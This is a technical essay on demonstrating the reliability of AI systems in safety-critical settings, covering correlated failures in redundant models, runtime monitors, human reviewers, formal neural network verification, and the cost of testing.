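The FAA does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so designers of the most critical aircraft systems have to include some form of backup. Redundancy might also help an applicant who cannot run a long enough test. If two components rarely fail, and fail for unrelated reasons, they will almost never fail together. The applicant could then test each one for a feasible time and multiply the two failure rates. This works for some hardware, but redundant software components fail on the same input far more often than multiplication predicts, and AI models share many of their mistakes.

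### Three components and a vote

In the simplest design, three components do the same job and a voter passes on any answer that at least two of them give. The system fails when two or more components fail on the same input:

P<sub>system</sub> = P(1 and 2 fail) + P(1 and 3 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − 2 × P(all three fail)

The system fails when at least two of its three components fail. If each component fails with probability p and the failures are independent, a given pair fails together with probability p<sup>2</sup> and all three with probability p<sup>3</sup>. Adding the probabilities for the three pairs gives 3p<sup>2</sup>, but each pair includes the case in which all three fail, so the sum counts that case three times. Subtracting 2p<sup>3</sup> leaves it counted once. The system's failure probability is then 3p<sup>2</sup> − 2p<sup>3</sup>, or about 3p<sup>2</sup> when p is small.

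Butler and Finelli applied this to a program that runs once a second, in three versions that each fail once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the system fails with a probability of 3 × 10<sup>-12</sup> per run, or about 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour. One version alone would fail 3.6 × 10<sup>-3</sup> times per hour, so voting seems to make the system over 300,000 times more reliable. Testers could demonstrate each version's failure rate with 95% confidence in 35 days, since that takes 3 million runs without a failure.

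Butler and Finelli note that, without independence, the same three versions could produce a system failure rate anywhere from zero to about 10<sup>-2</sup> per hour. That upper limit counts every failure of any version as a system failure. But at least two versions must fail for the system to fail, so the limit is half as high, at 5.4 × 10<sup>-3</sup> per hour. The system would reach that rate if failures always came in pairs, and voting would then be worse than using one version.

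Even a tiny overlap between the components' failures invalidates the calculation. Suppose a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that make all three fail at once. The system's failure probability is then about 3p<sup>2</sup> + βp. If p is 10<sup>-6</sup>, shared failures account for most of that probability once β exceeds 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, or about one in every 330,000 of a component's failures.

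### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Hardware engineers can give physical reasons, such as separate power supplies and shielding, for expecting redundant components to fail independently. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification and a voter compares the outputs, in the hope that the programs will contain different mistakes. But physical separation doesn't prevent shared mistakes in software, because people who read the same specification may misread it in the same way.

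*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities each wrote a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, producing 27 versions. Each version had to pass 200 test inputs, and the researchers then ran it on a million more, drawn to resemble real use. Six versions never failed, the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input, and the worst was 0.009. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyses the data, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the 127 expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

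Voting among groups of three versions still cut the average failure rate to 0.00004 per input, about 18 times lower than for single versions. The formula 3p<sup>2</sup> predicts 0.0000015, about 27 times lower than the measured rate.

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who had helped invent the method, and several of his former students. They said that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually, that its 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that it had left out essential parts of the method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a process that requires diversity, isolates the teams and sets protocols for any communication between them. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, the critics had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

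Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a voter compares outputs, so programs that fail on the same input are a problem even if their faults differ. Some coincident failures in their experiment came from apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. The UCLA researchers had not tested statistically for independence. A NASA-led group had, using 20 programs and a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not suffice for life-critical software, but said nobody had shown that better ones prevented coincident failures.

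The amount of overlap seems to vary. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002, which is only about twice what 3p<sup>2</sup> predicts. The stricter method may be part of the reason. But those programs also failed more often, so chance would account for a larger share of their coincident failures.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when the versions agree on a wrong answer, since otherwise the voter finds no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that, by this definition, a program that always aborted would be perfectly reliable. The right definition depends on the use. If three prescribing AIs disagree, the system can refer the patient to a doctor and do little harm, but a flight control system that produces no output has failed.

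### A hundred quiet years

Butler and Finelli show why an applicant cannot use testing to prove that its components fail independently when failure rates are very low. Suppose each version fails with a probability of 10<sup>-5</sup> per hour, so the probability for any pair would be about 10<sup>-10</sup> if failures were independent, but coincident failures actually occur 10<sup>-7</sup> times per hour. In 100 years of continuous operation, the expected number of coincident failures is 0.09, and there is a 92% chance of seeing none. Each version would meanwhile have failed about nine times by itself. This would look like good evidence of independence, and an assessor who accepted it would put the system's failure rate at 3 × 10<sup>-10</sup> per hour, over 300 times too low.

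Showing with 95% confidence that coincident failures occur at a rate below 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour takes 3,400 years of testing without one. Testing a complete system to the same rate takes just as long. The system is at least as likely to fail as any given pair of redundant components is to fail together, so every pair must meet the limit set for the whole system. Experiments can reveal dependence when coincident failures are common enough to observe, but they cannot establish independence at the rates that aviation requires.

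### How often AI models make the same mistakes

A developer can add redundancy to an AI system cheaply by asking several models the same question. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how different models' mistakes are by comparing the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. On a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

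Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options attract every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using other models' wrong answers to estimate how attractive each option was. On ten benchmarks, pairs among its 38 models still shared more failures than chance would produce.

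A majority vote can fail when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

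In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and asked each for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if versions failed independently.

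Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups, and they regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful. The formula 3p<sup>2</sup> predicts less than one failure per million. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, single versions would have averaged 173 failures, so discarding it would have achieved most of what voting did.

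Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. They kept programs that passed three basic tests. On average, 88% of these solved their problem completely. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

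Vision models make overlapping errors too. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran several object detectors on images from a driving simulator. The first detector got 19% of objects wrong, counting missed objects and false detections. It and a second detector were both wrong on 9.6% of objects. The two had an average error rate of 18.5%, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on at most 3.4%.

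### Why the mistakes overlap, and what reduces the overlap

Models make the same mistakes partly because they share origins. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that errors overlap more between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between accurate models, even from different companies. One likely reason is that accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are concentrated on questions that are hard for every model or that have a wrong answer in the key.

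Difficult inputs also make programs more likely to fail together. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs' failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs. In the repeat of the 1986 experiment, most failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three programming languages.

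Nogueira and colleagues found that using different prompts barely reduced shared failures, while using different models reduced them somewhat. Tieman and Markou estimated how differently two models write by measuring how much smaller their answers became when compressed together rather than separately. Their chance-corrected measure of shared failure was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared failure in this way.

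The equivalent for vision is a detector with a different design. Nagao and Machida found that two detectors from the YOLO family were both wrong on the same 15.6% of objects, while the best pair of dissimilar designs shared errors on 7.1%. One detector, run on images from five cameras spaced 30 centimetres apart, was wrong in every view on 9.7% of objects. Five different detectors run on one image were all wrong on 4.4%. But voting does not recover every object that at least one detector gets right. The best vote in their main comparison, among four detectors, scored 0.609 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 0.588 for the best single detector.

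Different sensors can fail for different physical reasons. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a camera blinded by the sun while a radar still measures distance. But redundant sensors alone do not protect against software faults that freeze or delay the data before the system combines it, or against a calibration fault that shifts the position of everything a sensor sees while the sensor appears to work normally. Low sun could affect all of the runway network's cameras, and one network interprets all their images. A position estimate from a radio landing beam would be a more independent check.

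### The voting example with a measured overlap

A β measured in the experiments can replace the assumption of independence in Butler and Finelli's example. After subtracting the 3p<sup>2</sup> expected from independent failures, the failure rate of the average group of three was about 5.5% of a single version's rate in the 1986 experiment and 34% in the repeat with AI agents.

| Assumption about shared failures | System failures per hour | Compared with one version (3.6 × 10<sup>-3</sup> per hour) |
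|---|---|---|
| None (independent failures) | 1.1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 330,000 times lower |
| β = 5.5%, as in the students' programs | 2.0 × 10<sup>-4</sup> | 18 times lower |
| β = 34%, as in the AI agents' programs | 1.2 × 10<sup>-3</sup> | 3 times lower |
| Failures always come in pairs | 5.4 × 10<sup>-3</sup> | 1.5 times higher |

With an overlap of 34%, three components would each need a failure rate of about 3 × 10<sup>-9</sup> for the system to meet a limit of 10<sup>-9</sup>, so voting would save the applicant very little testing.

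These values of β come from programs that failed hundreds of times per million inputs, and nobody can check that the same share applies to programs that fail once per million. The overlap could be smaller for very reliable components, but Kim, Garg and colleagues' finding about accurate models gives some reason to doubt this.

Diverse redundancy, the use of differently built components for the same job, can still be a good way to build a system. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, point to aircraft flight controls and railway signalling that have proved very reliable over long service. But they consider calculating how much a particular design has gained from diversity about as hard as assessing the complete system without looking inside it.

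### A simple monitor and a safe fallback

Another design gives the job to one complex AI component and adds a runtime monitor, which switches to a safe fallback when the AI crosses a limit. A robotaxi's monitor might measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and brake if the car is about to get too close to stop in time. The prescribing AI's monitor might check each order against a table of maximum doses and forbidden drug combinations, and send any order that breaks a rule to a doctor for review.

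The monitor only has to recognise unacceptable answers, not find the right one, so it can be simple enough for engineers to examine completely and perhaps prove correct. Burns and Littlewood use this difference in complexity to avoid the problem of coincident failures, building on earlier work by Littlewood and John Rushby. They consider two channels, separate components that can each keep the system safe. Channel A is complex, and assessors can show only that it rarely fails. Channel B is simple enough that it may have no faults.

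1. The system fails only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it contains a fault, so the probability that both fail is no higher than the probability that A fails and B contains a fault.
3. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about B, which does not change from one hour to the next. For an assessor who knows A's failure rate, it gives no information about whether A will fail in a particular hour.
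4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied: system failure rate ≤ (A's failure rate) × (probability that B contains a fault).

If channel A fails at most 10<sup>-3</sup> times per hour and channel B has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, the system fails at most 10<sup>-6</sup> times per hour. This doesn't follow if we know only that each channel fails at most 10<sup>-3</sup> times per hour, because the channels may fail together. For example, both may fail in fog, so A is more likely to have failed when B has. Without further evidence, an assessor could claim only that the system fails at most 10<sup>-3</sup> times per hour, the same as a single channel.

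The bound is cautious, since it assumes that a faulty B fails every time A does. However, assessors have to judge the probability that B contains a fault, because no test measures it directly. Burns and Littlewood think an assessor could defend a figure below 10<sup>-3</sup> for a simple, well-tested channel, but they also describe how such confidence can be misplaced. In 1994 researchers published a proof about the timing of messages on a network used in cars, and manufacturers relied on it for at least 20 million vehicles. In 2007 other researchers found a flaw in the analysis that could make its results unsafe.

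The assessor's two estimates can also be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the engineers misunderstood the hazard. If they did, A fails 10<sup>-2</sup> times per hour and B has a 10% chance of containing a fault. Otherwise, the figures are 10<sup>-4</sup> and 10<sup>-3</sup>. Multiplying the two averages gives 1.2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> failures per hour, but the correct method, multiplying the figures within each case and then averaging, gives 10<sup>-4</sup>, over eight times higher. Burns and Littlewood avoid this problem by considering only missed deadlines, assuming that the deadlines are right, and analysing the two channels by different methods.

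It is harder to assume that a monitor is free of faults when it depends on perception. Engineers might prove that a robotaxi's braking rule is correct, but the rule still relies on a sensor to detect the obstacle. If the radar cannot detect a cardboard box, the monitor will fail every time the car meets one, and the assessor cannot call it free of faults for that hazard. The assumption is more plausible for the monitor that checks an ordered dose against a table of maximum doses, provided the patient's weight and other data are correct.

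The bound also covers only the hazards that the monitor checks. Suppose the prescribing AI issues one dangerous order in 10,000, half of these are overdoses, and the dose table has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault. The bound for overdoses is then 5 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per prescription. Other dangerous orders, such as the wrong drug at a normal dose, still occur at a rate of 5 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, so the monitor only halves the total.

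### Missed dangers, false alarms and missing fallbacks

Most monitors that use sensors have a threshold. Adjusting it to make the monitor more sensitive reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms, which cause problems of their own. Suppose that a robotaxi's driving software makes one error per 100,000 miles that would cause a crash, and that the monitor misses 1% of these errors. In 10 million miles, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 errors.

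Suppose also that the monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. At 20 miles per hour, it makes 1,800 checks per mile and triggers an unnecessary emergency stop about every 560 miles, or 18,000 times in 10 million miles. If one such stop in 10,000 leads to a crash, for instance because the car behind cannot brake in time, false alarms cause 1.8 crashes while missed errors cause one. The monitor still reduces crashes from 100 to about three, but a more sensitive setting that halved the misses and tripled the false alarms would raise the total to about six.

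The 1% miss rate also has to hold for the errors that the driving software makes. A monitor that misses 1% of obstacles overall might miss far more in heavy rain, when the software also makes most of its errors. Testers therefore need to measure the monitor on the software's failures, which are rare if the software is good.

A monitor also needs something safe to switch to. A robotaxi can usually stop, though not safely on a railway crossing. The prescribing AI can refer a patient to a doctor, which is safe unless the patient needs the drug at once. For many flight control functions, the system can never safely do nothing. An aircraft that has just touched down at about 70 metres per second cannot stop immediately, so if the monitor rejects the network's position estimate, something else must steer within seconds.

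In such cases the fallback has to perform the essential part of the job. Burns and Littlewood's channel B runs the critical computations and leaves out extras such as health monitoring and trend analysis. The argument for multiplying probabilities then requires the fallback to be simple enough that it may be free of faults. If safe steering needs a second neural network, the assessor must again estimate how often two fallible channels fail together.

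### The human checker

A person who checks an AI's output is also a redundant component. An error gets through if the AI makes it and the reviewer misses it, so the failure rate is

P(AI errs) × P(reviewer misses the error, given that the AI has made it and shown its answer)

A doctor reviewing an AI's answers may miss its errors much more often than errors in general. Cases the AI gets wrong may also be hard for the doctor, and seeing the AI's answer may influence the doctor's own.

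In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, that share fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 45% for very experienced ones.

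If those figures applied to an AI that errs once in 1,000 cases, between 5.5 and 8 errors in 10,000 cases would get past the reviewer. An assessor who assumed radiologists always err 20% of the time would expect only two to get past. The experiment is only a rough guide to other tasks, since a wrong grade on a mammogram is a subtler error than a tenfold overdose. The wrong suggestions were also much more common than they would be in a good system. If one order in 10,000 were dangerous, a doctor who reviews 100 orders a day would see about two dangerous orders a year, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

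Doctors would check the AI's order more independently if they wrote their own before seeing it. But this would take as long as prescribing without the AI, which would remove much of the reason for using it. A regulator could require this step only for the most dangerous drugs.

Using another AI as the reviewer saves that time but brings back the problem of shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues had language models mark other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company.

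An assessor can avoid estimating the overlap by testing the AI and the reviewer together. The Swedish breast screening trial did this, and its result includes any influence the AI had on the radiologists, but the trial needed 105,934 women. Planting known dangerous orders requires fewer cases, although doctors may find invented errors easier to spot. To measure the second probability in the formula, testers should therefore use errors the AI has made and present them as the AI did.

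## Proving properties of the trained model

Testers can try only some of the inputs a system might receive. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated region. It treats the trained network as a fixed formula, so the engineers need access to its weights. Given the network, the region and the property, a verification tool proves the property, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time. A completed proof needs no confidence level and no assumption that tests are independent.

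### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The input x is an aircraft's position across the runway, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge, and the output y is its distance from the centre line. Each hidden neuron applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

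Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network.

1. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1.
2. Each neuron's output therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum lies between 0 and 2.

An upper bound of 2 does not prove the property, even though y never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because the last step adds two maximum values that cannot occur together. One neuron reaches 1 only at the right edge of the runway, and the other only at the left edge.

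Splitting the region tightens the bound. When x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives at most 1, so y is at most 1. The same bound holds between 0 and 1, with the neurons reversed. The two halves cover the whole region, so this proves the property. The split does not have to be ideal. Cutting at 0.2 gives upper bounds of 1.2 and 1, both below 1.5.

Better bounds can also reduce the need to split. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1. The strongest current tools combine such lines with splitting.

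If the limit were 0.9 instead, the property would be false, and a tool would return a counterexample such as x = 1.

Splitting takes far more computation in larger networks. Each neuron whose input could be positive or negative creates two cases, so 300 undecided neurons could create 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that the verification problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case, solving it probably takes exponentially longer as networks grow. In practice, a tool can often avoid splitting on most neurons, because the sign of their input never changes within the region or does not affect the property.

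### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

Katz and colleagues developed their method on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks of 300 ReLU neurons each, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Each network takes in the speeds and courses of the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and outputs either advice to turn or "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course.

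These networks became a standard test for verification tools. Some of the original proofs took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools in this annual competition settled all 186 collision-avoidance cases within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them. It also won the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The main track grew from 16 sets of problems in 2025 to 24 in 2026.

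The table gives the winning tool's results on some of the 2026 problems. It ran on one rented machine with a single graphics processor.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per case | Cases settled | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
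| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 15 minutes (average) | 60 of 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes (average) | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |

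The tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track cases, or 94%. In more than a third of those, it found a counterexample, which shows that the network lacks the property being checked.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every case for a network of 138 million parameters but only 62% for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. In some of the large network's cases, only one pixel could change, so most neurons had a fixed sign. Transformers also contain operations more complicated than ReLU, which are harder to bound.

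The shares of cases settled do not measure how often engineers could verify their own networks, because the organisers of each problem set chose its cases. For the transformers, they removed the cases that a simple method could prove and nearly all those with known counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but a tool that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems, so its perfect score on the transformers is weak evidence.

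Even the largest network in the competition is far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters. The sentence classifier has only 4,000 parameters because a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof's usefulness depends on the property proved. Proving that the collision-avoidance networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close does not show that the turn they advise avoids a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. When verification produces a counterexample, engineers must decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

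Good properties are easiest to write when the inputs are physical quantities. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some properties require the estimate to change in the right direction when a sensor reading shifts, and others require it to stay within an expected range for given readings. The winning tool proved 45 of these 62 cases and refuted the rest. A doctor could write similar rules for a small dosing network, for example, that the dose of a certain drug must never rise as kidney function falls.

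Nobody can define in terms of pixel values which images contain a pedestrian, so researchers usually prove robustness instead. They take a photograph with a known label and prove that the network gives the same label to every image that differs only slightly from it. The proof doesn't cover other photographs of pedestrians. In one problem set on indoor scenes, the slight differences came from moving the camera about a hundredth of a millimetre.

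Even this limited property often cannot be proved. The 2026 competition included a set of image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. The most accurate standard-sized one labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, but its label was provably stable for only 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps labelled 57.2% correctly and was provably stable for 35.5%. Some of the remaining images have counterexamples, and for others the tool ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. The share of images without a proof is thousands of times too high for a limit of 10<sup>-4</sup> failures per image.

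For the taxiing problem in the table, researchers took another approach, which could apply to the runway network. They trained an image generator to draw the view from an aircraft, given its position, its heading and two numbers that control the surroundings. They joined the generator to the network that steers by these images and proved properties of the pair. The region then has four inputs, and an engineer can state the limits of each. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can draw, so it leaves out puddles and worn paint if the generator never learned to draw them.

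The arithmetic in the proof can also differ from the arithmetic on the aircraft's computer. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computer chips round numbers, so an output very close to the limit could satisfy the property in the proof but violate it in use. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for checking counterexamples in 2026, but they note that results in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. Engineers can reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

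Verification tools also contain faults. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The second-placed tool gave none, although its developers had used an AI coding agent to write it in two months. The organisers aim in the long term to require each tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. An assessor would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the tools.

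### Estimating how often small changes cause errors

A proof of robustness fails if a single input in the region breaks the property, however unlikely that input is. For certification, it may be more useful to know what share of the region breaks it. In the hand-worked example with a limit of 0.9, the network fails when x is below −0.9 or above 0.9, which is 10% of the region. Exact counting finds this share by splitting the region until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but it becomes too slow even for fairly small networks.

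RoMA, the method behind Levy and Perl's proposed certificate, estimates the share by fitting a normal curve to the network's scores for its highest-scoring wrong answer. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, use about 1,000 randomly changed copies of each input and first test whether the scores follow a normal curve. If the scores don't, Levy and Katz apply the standard Box-Cox transformation and test again. The area under the curve above a limit, such as 0.6, gives the failure probability. When a score is below this limit, the system could warn its operator that the network is unsure.

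For one photograph, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The limit of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the failure probability was about 4%. For another photograph, the limit was 3.71 standard deviations above the mean after the transformation, so the failure probability was about one in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate by counting failures would take 30,000 failure-free samples.

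RoMA needs fewer samples because it assumes that the bell curve continues beyond the observed scores. This assumption can fail, as it does for the small runway network. If x is equally likely to take any value in the region, y is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation gives an 8% chance that y exceeds 0.9, but the true chance is 10%. It also gives a 3% chance that y exceeds 1.05, although y cannot exceed 1.

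The normality test would catch this example, but it cannot detect a rare fault that the sample misses. If the network fails badly in one 100,000th of the region, 1,000 random samples have a 99% chance of missing that part entirely. The sampled scores could then fit a bell curve and lead RoMA to estimate a failure rate close to zero. Passing the test shows only that the sample contains no large departure from normality, although Levy and Katz say that the test guarantees a sound result.

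Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with the exact count on six small synthetic networks, and the two differed by at most one percentage point. But those networks failed on between 10.6% and 95% of the region, so the comparison does not test rare failures. For the network with the lowest failure rate, RoMA gave 9.6% instead of the true 10.6%, an error in the unsafe direction. The exact count failed to finish within 24 hours on all five collision-avoidance networks the researchers tried, although Levy and Perl present the comparison as a check on those networks. RoMA produced estimates of 0.8% to 2.8% for them in under 16 minutes, but there were no exact counts to compare these with.

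### When the normality assumption fails

Only 13% of the 10,000 test images that Levy and Katz examined had normally distributed scores before any transformation. With the transformation, RoMA gave a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another, and returned "Fail" for the rest. Levy and Katz suspect that RoMA often fails when the scores are spread almost evenly, as in the runway example.

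They suggest taking a larger sample or evaluating other inputs. Switching inputs would bias an average robustness figure if the network is least reliable on the images that RoMA cannot handle. Levy and Perl propose narrowing the region until the scores become normal and marking the rest as uncertified. That is more honest, but the system may still encounter uncertified inputs in use.

Another option is to check every case, which Levy and Perl also suggest for regions small enough to allow it. Levy, Ashrov and Katz did this for typing errors. They replaced each character in 1,821 sentences with every other possible character and found that a language model still classified 94.6% of the variants correctly. Because the list of errors is finite, the result is exact and needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

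*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) applies the same method to a whole category of outputs by averaging the estimates over many inputs with the same label. Results can differ widely between labels. In Levy and Katz's experiment, small changes caused errors in 2.9% of cases for cats and 0.6% for trucks. A certifying body could therefore set a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs.

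### Choosing between a proof, an estimate and a proven monitor

A proof is worth seeking when the network has few inputs, the inputs have physical meaning and an expert can write down the rule the network should follow. A proof can then greatly reduce testing. Suppose engineers prove that a collision-avoidance network never makes a given dangerous error within a region containing 99.9% of real encounters. The overall rate of that error is then at most 0.001 times the rate outside the region. A failure-free test on 299 encounters from outside the region would show with 95% confidence that the rate there is below 10<sup>-2</sup>, so the overall rate is below 10<sup>-5</sup> per encounter. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 failure-free encounters.

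This calculation requires knowing what share of real cases falls in the region. For collision avoidance, an assessor can estimate that share from flight records. The calculation does not work for robustness proofs around photographs, because almost no new image from the road will be within a few brightness steps of a test image. Such proofs can help developers compare networks, but they do little to support a claimed failure rate.

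For large models and models whose developers will not share the weights, the certifying body has to rely on sampling. Counting failures on realistic cases takes more tests than RoMA but does not depend on a curve having a particular shape. RoMA is better suited to finding a model's weakest categories or comparing two versions, where an error of one percentage point may not matter.

When the main model is too large to verify, engineers can try to prove the surrounding monitor correct. Burns and Littlewood's argument for multiplying two channels' probabilities requires a simple channel that probably contains no faults, and a proof is strong evidence that it contains none. The 2026 competition included small networks that work as safety certificates for controllers. Each network marks a set of safe states, and the tool tries to prove that the controller can never leave it. These networks had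 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, and the winning tool settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. Such proofs rely on a model of how the machine moves. In a similar problem, another neural network approximated a small drone's motion, so a real drone could behave differently from the one in the proof.

The prescribing AI's monitor may not need a neural network. If its table of forbidden drug pairs covers 2,000 drugs, there are about 2 million possible pairs, and a computer can check that the monitor blocks every forbidden one. This proves that the software follows the table, but pharmacists still have to establish that the table is right.

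## Deciding how much evidence is worth its cost

Earlier evidence, redundancy and proof can shorten a test, but someone still has to decide when to stop testing. More evidence is worth collecting only if it could change the decision about release, and if the harm this would prevent is greater than the cost of the evidence. A developer can roughly estimate both.

### What each test costs

Running an AI system on a test case is usually the cheap part of testing it. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) puts the cost of running a coding agent on all 500 software repairs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark at about $225, or 45 cents a task. *BABA-Bench* (2026) estimates $1.44 per simulated case for one model acting as a patient's advocate. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), 1,800 simulated robot episodes cost $4,936, or $2.74 each.

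Long tasks can make a benchmark expensive to run. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one model through a coding benchmark once cost over $2,200, and proposes stopping a run once a predictor can forecast its outcome with high confidence. Developers can also run fewer tasks, but *Evaluating More with Less* found that tasks chosen to reveal failures sooner can give a less accurate estimate of the overall success rate.

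Judging the results usually costs more than running the tests. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review of an AI's prescription costs $12.50. Automated judges can be slow too. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a set-up at the UK's defence research laboratory in which one processor core ran 320 cases a second. The software under test could have run about a million a second, but the program that checked its answers took most of the time. At 320 cases a second, one core could still finish the 4.6 million failure-free tests needed to show a failure rate of 10<sup>-6</sup> or lower at 99% confidence in four hours. Doctors reviewing as many prescriptions would need 384,000 hours, at a cost of $58 million.

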